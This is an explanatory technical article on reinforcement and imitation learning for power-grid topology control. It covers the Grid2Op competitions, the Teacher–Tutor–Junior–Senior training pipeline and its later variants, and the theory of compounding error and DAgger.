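# Senior and junior agents in operational control: how a supervising policy trains, guides and overrides a learner

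## The controlled system and the roles of the agents

Some automated control systems have two decision-makers, a senior policy and a junior one. The senior policy has the authority to teach, correct or replace the junior. A policy is a rule, written by hand or learned from data, for choosing an action based on observations, so the senior policy can be a program, a trained agent or a person. The junior is usually a learner that is not yet trusted to act alone.

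Power-grid control is the clearest example of senior and junior agents. Researchers in that field share a public simulator and a series of competitions, and one team's 2020 entry named its four training stages Teacher, Tutor, Junior and Senior. The stages do not form a chain of command, although their names suggest one. Understanding why requires some knowledge of the grid.

### The operator's job

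A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations to the substations that supply towns and factories. Operators monitor and run it around the clock from a control centre. In *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*, Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020) list three conditions that must always hold: no line carries more than its thermal limit, voltage stays within a set range, and generation matches consumption. The agents in this field deal almost entirely with the thermal limits, because their simulator handles voltage and balance.

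A line has a thermal limit because current heats it, and the heat grows with the square of the current. A hot line expands and sags, and if it sags far enough, current can jump to the ground. Kelly and colleagues give this as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. Disconnecting an overloaded line is safer than letting it sag, but the power it carried then moves to the remaining lines and may overload one of them. Engineers call a chain of such disconnections a cascading failure.

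The operator cannot send power from a chosen generator to a chosen town, because current divides among the available paths according to their resistance. But the operator can change the paths. Kelly and colleagues rank the remedies from cheapest to most expensive: switching whole lines in or out, rearranging the connections inside a substation, ordering generators to produce more or less, and, as a last resort, cutting off customers.

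In the grid literature, a topology action usually means rearranging the connections inside a substation. A substation contains metal bars, called busbars, to which lines, generators and consumers connect. When everything is on one busbar, the substation acts as a single junction. Moving some of the connections to a second busbar turns it into two junctions, and power that used to pass straight through must take another route. Han, Xu and Hill (2026) point out in *Power Grid Topology Control* that topology control costs very little because it needs only the remotely controlled circuit breakers that modern grids already have. Substation splits make up most of the manual interventions at RTE, the French transmission operator, according to Lerousseau (2021) in *Design and implementation of an environment for Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN)*.

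Lightning or a broken component can remove a line without warning, so operators keep lines below their limits and also follow the N-1 rule, under which the grid should stay within its limits after losing any one element. In most of this work, that element is a line. According to Lerousseau, dispatchers check the rule by simulating the present grid with each element missing in turn and looking for overloads. A grid with no overloaded lines can still fail this check, and the operator then has to act before anything has gone wrong.

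### The simulator and the competitions

Kelly and colleagues argue that operators have more switching options than they can simulate in the time available, so they rely on experience. RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019 to test whether learned agents could do better. The first used a test grid with 14 substations. For the robustness track of the NeurIPS 2020 competition, the organisers used a grid with 36 substations and added an opponent, a program that disconnects heavily loaded lines at random times. Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) report in *Managing power grids through topology actions* that an agent on that grid can choose from 66,918 topology actions.

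Since 2020 the competitions have run on Grid2Op, an open-source Python package. It advances in five-minute steps, so a week lasts 2,016 steps. At each step the agent receives the state of the grid, including flows, production, consumption and switch positions, and returns an action. A power-flow calculation then produces the next state. The run ends early if any consumer loses supply.

The number that matters most is the line loading, written ρ:

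ρ = current on the line ÷ thermal limit of the line

A line at ρ = 0.8 has a fifth of its capacity to spare, and a line above 1 is overloaded. Agents usually monitor the highest ρ anywhere on the grid. The default settings in Grid2Op's *Parameters* allow an ordinary overload for two steps, and Lehna and colleagues say the line disconnects automatically at the third step in a row, or about 15 minutes. It then stays disconnected for at least ten steps. By default the agent may rearrange only one substation and switch only one line per step, and in the competitions it must also wait before it changes the same equipment again. It may therefore not have time to correct a poor choice.

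Every agent has to outperform a baseline that takes no action. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes this do-nothing baseline as "already robust most of the time" and far better than random switching. But when Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) tested it on a 14-substation grid in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, it completed only 3 of 100 three-week episodes. Each episode has 6,048 steps, and 15 minutes of trouble can be enough to end it.

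Marot, Donnot and colleagues, who organised the NeurIPS 2020 competition, set a score of 0 for the do-nothing baseline, 80 for completing a scenario and 100 for completing it with a further 20% saving in operating cost (*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, 2021). An immediate blackout scored −100. The winner of the robustness track averaged 59.26 over 24 test weeks, well short of the 80 or more that surviving every week would have earned, while the organisers' hand-written expert system scored roughly 25.

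Since inaction works so often, designers set an activation threshold, a line loading below which the system is left alone and the agent is not consulted. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to a warning flag in one of the two winning entries of 2019 and report that all later solutions adopted it. Lehna and colleagues set their threshold at 0.9, but use a fixed rule to reconnect lines at any loading. A high threshold leaves little time to act, while a low one encourages needless switching. The threshold is also a hand-written rule that determines when the learned agent can act.

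### How a policy learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. On the grid, the designer might reward each step survived and each line kept below its limit. Imitation learning needs no reward. It uses records of situations and an expert's choices to train the learner to make the same choice in the same situation. The learner can start from a competent example, but its own mistakes may lead it into situations that the records don't cover.

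Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, often to obtain a smaller or more readable copy. It overlaps with learning from an expert when the expert is itself a trained model. A language-model agent chooses actions using a large language model, which is a network trained to predict text. The model receives the situation as text and responds with an action, often by calling other software.

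A student trained to copy a teacher can outperform it. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a neural network by reinforcement learning and distilled it into a decision tree with 100 leaves. They then compared the two in a closed-loop test, in which an agent's actions change the situations it meets next. The network finished 37 of the 100 episodes and the tree finished 59. They explain that the trained network still chose partly at random and so sometimes picked a weak action, whereas the tree always gives the same answer to the same input. This is one network on one small grid, and longer training might reverse the order.

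### One overloaded line

In Lerousseau's example of a topology action, a line exceeds its thermal limit of 100 and returns to that limit once the operator splits a substation. Some invented figures show how an agent would handle a similar case.

A neighbouring line has just failed, and the current on the line has jumped from 85 to 108. Its loading is now 1.08, above the activation threshold of 0.9, so the agent must propose an action. A simple rule-based agent would propose every action on its list, while a trained network would propose only the few it ranks highest. Suppose the two remaining candidates are splitting substation A and splitting substation B.

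Grid2Op lets the agent simulate a candidate action before applying it to the grid, using forecasts of production and consumption for the next step. The agent simulates both candidates and inaction, and records the highest loading each produces anywhere on the grid. It can then repeat each simulation with one more line disconnected, trying each line in turn, and keep the worst result.

| Candidate (invented figures) | Highest ρ at the next step | Highest ρ after the worst further line loss |
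|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.10 | 1.34 |
| Split substation A | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Split substation B | 0.91 | 1.25 |

An agent that looks one step ahead chooses B, while one that applies the N-1 rule chooses A, which leaves less room now but survives another failure. Lehna and colleagues built the N-1 search into their agents and note that it takes more computation. With 200 candidates and ten lines to test, it needs 2,000 simulations instead of 200, so they test only a subset of lines.

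Suppose the agent settles on A. Grid2Op checks that the action is legal, for instance that the same substation wasn't rearranged too recently, then executes it and calculates the real next state. This may differ slightly from the forecast. If the line ends up at 1.01 instead of 0.96, the agent must try again, and substation A may no longer be available.

Even within a single agent, proposing actions and choosing among them are separate steps. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* describes the usual arrangement, in which a neural network or a hand-written rule supplies a short list of actions and the agent simulates them to choose one. Marot and colleagues found that all of the ten best teams on each track of the NeurIPS 2020 competition used simulation. Agents often treated the network's top-ranked action as a candidate rather than the final choice.

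### Two meanings of "senior"

Seniority can mean a later stage of training, as when a medical student becomes a consultant and is senior to her earlier self. It can also mean authority while the system is operating, such as that of a driving instructor who has a second brake pedal while the pupil drives.

The grid pipeline uses the word in the same sense as the consultant's case. As Lehna and colleagues describe it, the Junior is a network that learns to imitate a rule-based expert. The Senior starts as a copy of the Junior's weights, the numbers that determine what a network does, and reinforcement learning then improves it. When the finished agent runs the grid, there is no separate Junior that could defer to it, ask it for help or have its actions overruled.

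In other systems, both policies are present at run time, and the senior one can override the junior when they disagree, as the instructor can. Evidence about one sense of "senior" does not apply to the other. A high score for the capitalised Senior supports training in stages, but it does not show that a junior does well to obey a senior, because no agent in that system obeys another.

### Three questions for any arrangement

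The labels "senior" and "junior" don't reliably show what each agent does, so it helps to ask which agent in a system proposes the action, which decides, and which learns from the other. The answers for four common arrangements follow.

| Arrangement | Who proposes? | Who decides? | Who learns from whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged training, as in the grid pipeline | The finished Senior | Simulation and fixed rules, working through the Senior's ranking | The Junior from the Tutor; the Senior from the Junior's weights, then from reward |
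| Intervention | The junior | The junior, unless the senior policy steps in | The junior, often from the senior policy's corrections |
| Deferral | The junior, or the senior policy once asked | The junior decides whether to hand over; the senior policy decides what it receives | The junior may learn when to ask |
| Coordinator over several agents | Each agent | The coordinator | Each may learn from reward, with no teacher among them |

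Intervention and deferral are easy to confuse because both can end with the senior policy's action on the grid. In intervention, the senior policy decides when to take over, so it must watch the junior all the time for signs of danger. Deferral leaves that decision to the junior, which must recognise the limits of its own competence. This is hard for the kind of learner that needs supervision.

Real systems do not always fit one row. Van der Sar and colleagues report that in the 2021 competition, an agent could raise an alarm to call for an operator's help, and it earned points if it did so in good time before a failure. As in deferral, the agent asked for help, but it did not hand over control. The third-placed team in a 2020 competition combined two trained agents of equal rank, activating one when a simulation check showed that the other had no good action.

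## From rule-based expert to trained agent in four stages

The four-stage pipeline came from a team at Huawei that entered the robustness track of the NeurIPS 2020 competition. Researchers call the entry Binbinchen, after the team's name on the leaderboard. It finished second with 46.89 points, as Marot and colleagues report, about 12 behind the winner. Lehna and colleagues chose to study it instead of the winning agent because all of its code was public and its steps were easier to follow.

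The team did not let a network learn from reward alone because there are over 60,000 topology actions and the grid fails easily. An untrained network acts more or less at random, and on a fragile grid nearly every random action ends badly, so the network gets little information about which actions were better. AI4REALNET's *MORL Extension of PPO for L2RPN (Grid2Op)*, a later version of the code from a European research project, preserves the team's explanation.

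The team also made the problem smaller. It ruled out changes to generator output because compensating the producers would usually cost more than the change was worth. It used a fixed rule to reconnect lines, since reconnecting a line nearly always helps. That left only the rearrangement of substations to learn.

### The Teacher draws up a list

The Teacher is a search program that produces a short list of useful actions. It runs through training scenarios and does nothing until a line's loading exceeds 0.925. It then simulates all 66,918 topology actions, carries out the one that gives the lowest maximum loading at the next step, and saves it. After many scenarios, a person sorts the saved actions by how often the Teacher chose them and keeps the most frequent.

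Lehna and colleagues found that more than 97.9% of those 66,918 actions rearrange a single substation, number 16. A formula in the survey by van der Sar and colleagues shows how one substation can have so many arrangements. Each element at a substation can connect to either of two busbars, and swapping the two busbars changes nothing, so a substation with n elements has 2ⁿ⁻¹ arrangements, less a few that would cut off a consumer or a generator. Before that subtraction, five elements give 16 arrangements and 17 give 65,536.

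The team also ran a second version of the Teacher that disconnects important lines before it searches, as the competition's opponent would. The team kept 62 actions from these runs and 146 from the ordinary ones, for a total of 208, or about 0.3% of the original number.

Sorting actions by frequency favours those that fix common problems. An action that is the only fix for a rare failure may appear in the records only a few times and be left off the list. No later stage can recover it, because the Tutor, the Junior and the Senior all choose from this list. The runs with forced outages reduce this risk by making some rare failures common in the records.

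The 0.925 threshold is from Lehna and colleagues, who chose their thresholds through preliminary experiments. Van der Sar and colleagues list different values for the 2020 entry: 1.0 for the Teacher, 0.925 for the Tutor, 0.9 for training the Senior and 0.999 for the finished agent. The 2020 agent may therefore have waited to act until a line was almost at its limit.

### The Tutor produces examples

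The Tutor searches the shorter list in the same way, which takes at most 208 simulations instead of 66,918. It leaves the grid alone when the loading is below 0.9. Above that, it simulates the legal actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted maximum loading. It also reconnects any disconnected line as soon as the rules allow.

This is already a complete agent. Lehna and colleagues report that it scored 44.69 on the competition's online data, compared with 52.42 for the team's trained agent. The trained agent's official score was lower, at 46.89, probably because the organisers computed the final ranking on a new set of hidden weeks.

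In the pipeline, the Tutor generates training data. Each time it acts, it records what it observed and what it chose. The team kept 1,221 of the 1,429 available observation values, including the date and time, production, consumption, line flows, switch positions and the waiting times on recently changed equipment.

### The Junior copies the Tutor

The Junior is a neural network that takes those 1,221 values as input and returns a probability for each of the 208 actions. The original had four layers of 1,000 neurons. The *Junior* page in CurriculumAgent's documentation for the 2023 version lists just over five million weights for a similar network with 806 possible actions.

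Training is ordinary imitation learning. For each recorded situation, the target gives the Tutor's choice a probability of 1 and every other action 0, and training adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to the target. Afterwards, the Junior's first choice matches the Tutor's about 37% of the time, and its top 20 choices include the Tutor's about 92% of the time. Random guessing would give 0.5% and 10%.

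The Junior's 37% agreement with the Tutor may understate how well it controls the grid. Suppose one action would bring the highest loading down to 0.880 and another would bring it down to 0.881. The Tutor takes the first, and the training target then treats the second as no better than an action that causes a blackout. Later work on soft labels addresses this weakness by grading every action. The team's own rough figures, which AI4REALNET reproduces, fit this explanation: the Junior has 30% exact agreement but a competition score of about 40, against 40 to 45 for the Tutor. It is unclear from the description whether the Junior's score includes a simulation check, which would catch many of its bad first choices.

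The top-20 figure is more informative about the finished agent, because that agent works down a ranked list of actions, simulating each one, and can still find a good action in eighth place.

### The Senior learns from reward

The Senior starts with the Junior's weights. It has the same list of actions as the Tutor but learns from the simulator's reward instead of searching for the lowest loading, according to CurriculumAgent's *Senior*. It is trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common algorithm in van der Sar and colleagues' review, where 11 of the 26 grid agents used it.

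In PPO, the network gives each action a probability, and the agent draws one at random according to those probabilities. Training also produces an estimate of how much reward usually follows from the current situation. The advantage, written A, is the reward that actually follows minus this estimate. Training raises an action's probability when its advantage is positive and lowers it when negative.

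The word "proximal" refers to a limit on how far one update can go. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO maximises the average of

min( r × A , clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds r within the stated range. For a good action, the expression stops growing once r reaches 1 + ε, so a larger change gains nothing. Lehna and colleagues used an ε of about 0.073. An action with a probability of 0.200 could therefore rise to about 0.215 before the incentive ran out, and the next round of data would have to justify any further rise. Small steps suit a network that starts from a competent copy, because one large update on a few lucky runs could destroy what it learned from the Tutor.

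During training, the simulator consults the Senior only when the loading passes 0.9. The agent also receives the reward accumulated over the steps in between, so an action that keeps the loading below this threshold for six hours brings more reward than one that does so for ten minutes. The Tutor cannot distinguish these actions because it compares loadings only at the next five-minute step. Lehna and colleagues discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.992 per decision, so a reward 100 decisions away still counts for a little under half its full value.

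Lehna and colleagues call the finished agent a hybrid of a rule-based agent and a trained one. It follows the Tutor's rules for waiting and reconnecting lines, but once the loading passes the threshold, it simulates actions in the order the network ranks them and stops at the first acceptable one. The Tutor instead looks for the best action in the set it is searching.

| Stage | Input | Method | Output | Choices made by hand |
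|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Training scenarios; all 66,918 topology actions | Simulates every action and takes the lowest next-step loading | A list of 208 actions | Threshold; which lines to disconnect; where to cut the list |
| Tutor | The 208 actions | Makes the same search over the short list | Pairs of observations and choices | Threshold; which observations to record |
| Junior | The Tutor's pairs | Imitation learning | Network weights | Network size; form of the training target |
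| Senior | The Junior's weights; the simulator's reward | PPO | A ranking of actions in each situation | Reward; threshold; surrounding rules |

### Two additions in 2023

Lehna and colleagues rewrote the competition code as CurriculumAgent, an open-source package that runs on any Grid2Op grid. They also changed how the agent chooses actions, first by adding a search that follows the N-1 rule.

This search judges each action by its worst result after one further outage, as in the earlier example of the overloaded line. Let ρ̂(a, l) be the highest loading anywhere on the grid when the program simulates topology action a together with the loss of line l. The search picks the action whose worst result is lowest:

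a* = argminₐ maxₗ ρ̂(a, l)

This is a min-max rule, the kind a chess player follows in assuming that the opponent will find the best reply. With three actions and two possible outages, the calculation might look like this:

| Action (invented figures) | ρ̂ if line 1 fails | ρ̂ if line 2 fails | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.85 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

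The rule picks B, the only action that keeps every line below its limit whichever line fails. C has the lowest figure in the table and the same average as B (0.975), but one of its two outcomes is an overload.

The rule doesn't account for how likely each outage is. If line 2 almost never failed, C might be more sensible. In the competition, though, the opponent often attacks and targets only ten known lines, so planning for the worst of those outages is reasonable.

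A Teacher running this search produced 300 more actions, bringing the list to 508. The improved Tutor tries those 300 first, then the 62 from the forced outages, and finally the 146 ordinary ones.

The second addition was topology reversion. On the original grid, every element is on the first busbar of its substation, and Lehna and colleagues assume that the grid is most stable in that state. Each split relieves one overload but may leave the grid in an unusual arrangement long after the overload has passed. So when the highest loading drops below 0.8, the agent simulates returning each changed substation to its original state, and reverts the best candidate if the result is better than doing nothing. Between 0.8 and 0.9 it leaves the grid as it is. Van der Sar and colleagues trace the idea to the winner of the 2020 competition, whose agent also returned to the original topology when the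 grid was safe.

### A tie between the Tutor and the Senior

Scores on this benchmark depend heavily on chance, because the random seed affects, for example, which line the opponent attacks. Lehna and colleagues therefore ran each agent 720 times, using 30 seeds for each of the competition's 24 test weeks.

| Agent | Mean score | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 |
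| Organisers' expert system | 26.45 | 4.52 |
| Original Tutor | 38.44 | 4.19 |
| Tutor with N-1 search | 41.88 | 4.11 |
| Tutor with N-1 search and reversion | 48.90 | 4.67 |
| Senior with both | 49.12 | 4.08 |

The two additions raised the Tutor's score by 27%, and each improvement was statistically significant. Replacing the improved Tutor with a trained network then added 0.22 points. The p-value for this difference was 0.85, meaning that if the two agents were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 85% of the time.

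A high p-value does not prove that the agents are equal. The published means and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2.0 to +2.5 points for the Senior's advantage. This rules out a gain close to the one from reversion, but not a small benefit or loss. The 30 seeds varied only the test conditions, so the experiment does not measure how much better or worse the Senior might have been after another training run.

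The spread across seeds also matters for interpreting the competition results. The original Tutor scored between 30.46 and 47.42 depending on the seed, and the improved Tutor between 41.80 and 58.23, so with an unlucky draw of seeds the improved Tutor could score lower than the original. The teams that came second, third and fourth in 2020 finished within four points of one another, which is less than one standard deviation of the scores across seeds.

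The original Senior performed poorly on all 30 seeds under Grid2Op version 1.7.1, and Lehna and colleagues left it out of the comparison without giving a score or a cause. The Huawei team had warned that the Senior might overfit, that is, learn peculiarities of its training conditions that do not hold elsewhere. The change of simulator version may have exposed this. The original Tutor still worked on the new version, perhaps because it simulates its actions afresh each time and has no trained weights that could become outdated.

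The experiment has no earlier Senior to compare with the new one, so we can't tell how much the N-1 actions and reversion helped. Van der Sar and colleagues also have weak grounds for presenting the new Senior's 49.12 as an improvement on the old entry's 46.89, because the numbers come from different simulator versions and test procedures.

The Senior was, however, faster than the improved Tutor. The Tutor works through its sets of actions in order, and in a difficult situation it can end up trying all 508 actions. The Senior ranks the whole list at once and usually finds an acceptable action sooner. Lehna and colleagues expect this to matter more on larger grids, where the lists are longer and trying every action may take too long.

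The two agents also behaved differently, at least in the one run that Lehna and colleagues examined in detail. The Tutor tended to divert power from substation 16 to the south-east and north-west, while the Senior sent it north-east. In one July week that every agent survived, the Tutors moved three substations away from the original topology at a point where the Senior needed only two changes. The improved Tutor then switched back and forth for some time, possibly because the loading hovered around its threshold. Such repeated switching would be hard on real equipment, but it barely affects the competition score.

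Both agents were still far from reliable. Each completed only 4 of the 24 weeks on every seed, and both failed most often in the winter weeks.

### How much the list of actions explains

Lehna and colleagues conclude from the tie that success depends largely on having the right set of actions. This is plausible, but the tie alone cannot establish it, because the improved Tutor and the Senior chose from the same 508 actions. The tie shows only that a trained ranking and a rule-based search do about equally well with that list and the same surrounding rules.

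The step that changed the list, adding the 300 N-1 actions, raised the Tutor's score by 3.44 points. That figure combines the effect of the new actions with the effect of putting them at the front of the queue. Reversion, the rule for undoing old actions, has little to do with the list but added 7.02 points, about twice as much. On these numbers, it mattered more than the new actions. Elsewhere in the same paper, Lehna and colleagues credit much of the score to rules such as reconnecting lines and simulating an action before executing it.

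Later competitions offer some evidence that the list matters. Van der Sar and colleagues report that the runner-up in 2021 took Binbinchen's 208 actions and controlled the grid by greedy search, with no trained network choosing the actions. In 2022, the second-placed team used the Teacher's method to compile a list of 314 actions and searched it by brute force. That team also tried reinforcement learning but could not beat its own search. These results suggest that a good list makes training less necessary, though both teams' entries had other components, and the 2022 entry could also change generator output.

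The third-placed entry of 2022, however, suggests that a randomly chosen list of actions can also do well, given enough simulation and a second kind of remedy. Its team picked 1,000 line-switching actions at random and combined them with changes in generator output. At each step, the agent took whichever option reduced the highest loading most. It used no substation actions and no learning.

A direct test would keep the rules and the method of choosing fixed and vary only the list, for instance by comparing the Teacher's 208 actions with many random lists of the same length. The nearest thing to such a test is in *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026), which gave a tree-search agent lists of 203, 142 and 82 actions on the smaller 14-substation grid. The agent trained fastest and most stably with the longest list, which left out only redundant actions. The shortest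 contained only arrangements meant to withstand a line failure, and Zetto and colleagues think it lacked unusual arrangements that the agent needed in extreme situations. Shortening a list can therefore hurt performance even when the principle behind the cuts is sound, though there may be no alternative on a grid with over 60,000 actions.

### Target topologies

In *HUGO*, Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2024) observe that human operators plan combinations of switching actions over several steps, while CurriculumAgent considers one substation at a time. A change that helps now may leave the grid in a worse position later. The next version of the pipeline therefore picks a target topology, a complete arrangement of all the substations that has proved stable, and then works out the steps to reach it.

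To find the targets, they ran the Tutor through training scenarios and recorded every arrangement in which it took no action, counting the steps it spent there. Loading tends to stay below the threshold in arrangements with high counts, so they kept the 500 with the highest counts.

The new agent uses different methods at different loadings:

- Above 0.95, the Senior picks a single substation action, as before.
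- Between 0.85 and 0.95, the agent compares the present arrangement with each of the 500 targets, simulates the combined changes, and heads for a target that would bring the highest loading below 0.85.
- Between 0.80 and 0.85, it does nothing.
- Below 0.80, it tries to return to the original topology.

Grid2Op allows only one substation change per step, so the agent queues the planned changes and carries them out one after another. Starting early gives it time to do this before an emergency. In an emergency, a four-step plan could come too late, so the Senior retains control above 0.95.

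In HUGO, Lehna and colleagues skipped the pipeline's first stage, the Teacher. Instead, they took 2,000 actions from the winner of the 2022 competition and added 30 that experts at RTE had selected. The Tutor, Junior and Senior then worked with those 2,030 actions. The grid was also larger, with 118 substations and 72,957 possible substation actions, and its scenarios assumed the 2050 energy mix, with less than 3% fossil fuel.

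Across 52 week-long scenarios with 20 seeds, the new agent scored 41.26 on average, against 37.13 for the Senior without target topologies, a significant difference (p = 0.0017). Median survival rose by a quarter, from 988 to 1,232 of 2,016 steps. The new agent also acts earlier, but a control Senior retrained with the lower threshold of 0.85 scored only 33.07, so acting earlier does not by itself account for the gain.

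Most of the targets the agent used differed from the original topology at only one or two substations. This fits the earlier result on reversion, since staying close to the original topology seems to be a large part of keeping these grids stable. The agent therefore rarely needed the long sequences that target topologies make possible.

The gain again came from a search rule added around the network, which was the same kind of Senior as before. HUGO does not test target topologies with the Tutor alone, so it is unclear whether the trained part was necessary.

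### From competition entry to baseline

When the organisers repeated the 2022 competition in 2023, the first two places went to agents built on CurriculumAgent, according to van der Sar and colleagues. The winner, from the French company La Javaness, used three Teachers: one for ordinary overloads, one for attacks on lines, and one for finding actions that would limit the damage of a future attack. Both teams added a mathematical optimiser that adjusts generator output, something the Huawei team had rejected as too expensive. Their success is therefore evidence that the pipeline is useful as a component, but we don't know how much the trained network contributed.

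In their 2025 survey, van der Sar and colleagues use the stage names to describe other people's work. They equate the two rule-based experts in a 2024 imitation-learning study with the Tutor, and the network trained on them with the Junior. AI4REALNET kept the whole training sequence and gave the Senior additional goals, such as lower emissions and a fairer distribution of line loading.

In 2026, Zetto and colleagues used the pipeline as one of the baselines for a newer method. They compared several approaches on the 14-substation grid, measuring how much of a four-week episode (8,064 steps) each agent survived.

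| Agent | Average share of episode survived |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10.5% |
| Plain PPO on topology actions | 40.3% |
| Four-stage pipeline | 51.2% |
| PPO with tuned rewards and added rules ("Rainbow") | 91.8% |
| Tree search with a simple survival reward | 98.4% |

The step from 40.3% to 51.2% comes closest to measuring what the stages add, because Zetto and colleagues kept the setup and settings of plain PPO and added only the staged training. The gain is worthwhile but much smaller than the one from tuned rewards and rules. However, this grid gives the pipeline less opportunity to help, because it has only a few hundred possible actions and the Teacher has little to cut. Coping with tens of thousands of actions was half of the reason for training in stages. The figures for the first three agents also don't come from repeated runs, unlike those for the last two.

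The leading agent's method comes from AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go. Once a line passes the threshold, the agent simulates many sequences of actions, extends the promising ones, and keeps the branch that survives longest. A trained network normally determines which actions such a search explores first. When Zetto and colleagues removed that guidance, the agent's peak survival fell only from 7,250 steps to 7,220, and it needed less training to reach its peak.

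They suggest on this basis that the "intelligence" in grid control may lie more in search and physical rules than in the learned policy. The 2023 tie, on a larger grid, was further evidence for this. But the tree-search agent took about 40 million training steps, while the Rainbow agent, which relies on a trained PPO policy and added rules, took about 100,000.

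## Choosing what the learner copies from the expert

The Junior learns only which of the Tutor's simulated actions scored best, not how close the others came. An expert can pass on more than its final choice, and some can also score the learner's actions.

| What the expert supplies | Training target | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One recorded action per situation (a hard label) | Probability 1 for the expert's choice and 0 for everything else | How close the other actions came |
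| Several acceptable actions with weights (a soft label) | The expert's weight for each action | Whatever the expert's scoring ignores, such as later effects |
| Samples from the expert's policy | A higher probability for each sampled action | The exact probabilities; a few samples may also include the expert's random slips |
| Scores on the learner's own actions | Probabilities closer to the expert's, in situations the learner reached | What happens after the scored step |

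### Compounding error

A learner that copies an expert almost perfectly can still fail badly because of compounding error. Its first mistake may lead to a situation that the expert would have avoided, so the records contain nothing like it. The learner is more likely to make another mistake there, which can take it further from anything it trained on.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the learner's error rate in situations taken from the expert's own runs. For plain copying,

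learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

The bound contains T squared because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and spoil all the steps that follow. With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the extra cost can reach 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is the maximum total cost for a run of that length. The bound therefore does not rule out complete failure by a learner that is right 99% of the time.

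This is a worst case, and many learners will do better. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a learner predicts a sequence, using each output as the input for the next prediction. By their formula, a learner that errs 1% of the time when given correct inputs is expected to make about 29 mistakes in 100 steps when it relies on its own outputs, compared with one if the mistakes did not affect one another.

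The bound improves if ε instead measures the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches. The extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

To see why, suppose the expert controls the whole run at first, and the learner then takes over one more step at a time. Each extra step adds cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert, and then it adds at most u. Over T steps, the added cost is at most uTε.

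With the same ε of 0.01 and 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 1 if u is 1 and at most 5 if u is 5. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as 100, and the bound is no better than before. On the grid, u is small for a poor switch that the expert can soon correct and very large for one that starts a cascading failure.

### The DAgger algorithm

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to train the learner on the situations it will actually meet. It works as follows:

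1. The expert runs the system, and a program records each situation and the expert's choice.
2. The learner trains on these records.
3. The learner runs the system, and the program records the situations it reaches.
4. The expert labels each of those situations with the action it would have chosen.
5. The program adds the new labels to all the earlier data and trains a new learner on the whole set.
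6. After repeating steps 3 to 5 many times, the designer keeps the learner that performs best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can also make some of the choices in step 3, because a weak learner may waste time in situations that a better learner would never reach. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the learner makes all the choices after the first round, often worked best.

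After enough rounds of DAgger, roughly in proportion to uT, at least one of its learners has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, a bound that grows linearly with the length of the run. However, ε is now the average error of the best single policy over all the situations that the successive learners reached. Those situations may be harder than the expert's, so a learner with an error rate of 0.01 on the expert's records may have a higher error rate on them.

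DAgger also needs an expert that can label new situations in every round. This suits a search program like the Tutor, which can run its simulations from any state the simulator can reproduce. A human expert would have to label thousands of situations, many caused by mistakes no competent operator would make.

Plain DAgger also gives every disagreement between learner and expert the same weight. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) extends the approach to learners that account for how each action affects later performance.

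### When plain copying is enough

More recent theory suggests that plain copying is less fragile than the T² bound implies. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) study copying with the logarithmic loss in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the expert's action. It is small when that probability is high and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

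Suppose there are n recorded runs and the learner could end up with any of M policies. Ignoring constants, the bounds on the extra cost are:

| Method | Bound on extra cost |
|---|---|
| Plain copying, older analysis | T² × log M ÷ n |
| DAgger | u × T × log M ÷ n |
| Plain copying with the logarithmic loss | T × log M ÷ n |

The last bound grows linearly with T, even if mistakes aren't recoverable. It requires that the expert always make the same choice in the same situation, that the learner apply one rule throughout the run, and that the expert's exact policy be among the M policies. Under these conditions, DAgger has no general advantage. If the expert chooses partly at random, quadratic growth can return.

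Foster and colleagues tested the result on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With rewards adjusted for run length, the copy did not fall further short of the expert on longer runs. They still expect interactive methods to help in practice, for example when the learner explores useful situations in its own runs or when the expert's policy is hard to represent.

Grid control may not meet the condition that the learner can represent the expert's policy. If the learner does not receive the forecasts that a rule-based expert uses in its simulations, two situations that call for different actions can look the same to the learner.

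### Hard labels and a few simulations

This may have happened in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2024), which trained a network on hard labels from two rule-based experts on the 14-substation grid. One was a greedy expert that chose actions as the Tutor does, and the other was an N-1 expert. The training set had 196,477 examples, and each run lasted one day.

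The network matched the expert's choice in about 76% of test situations. Class imbalance was one reason it did no better. A few actions made up most of the examples, and the network chose the rare ones even less often than the experts had. But imbalance cannot explain all the errors, because the network was right only 61% of the time on the fifth most common action.

The other reason was overlap between situations that called for different actions. De Jong and colleagues took 2,500 examples and found the most similar recorded situation for each. The network was right 93% of the time when the expert had chosen the same action in both situations, but only 44% of the time when the expert had chosen different actions. The researchers suspect that the missing forecasts caused the overlap and suggest adding them to the network's input.

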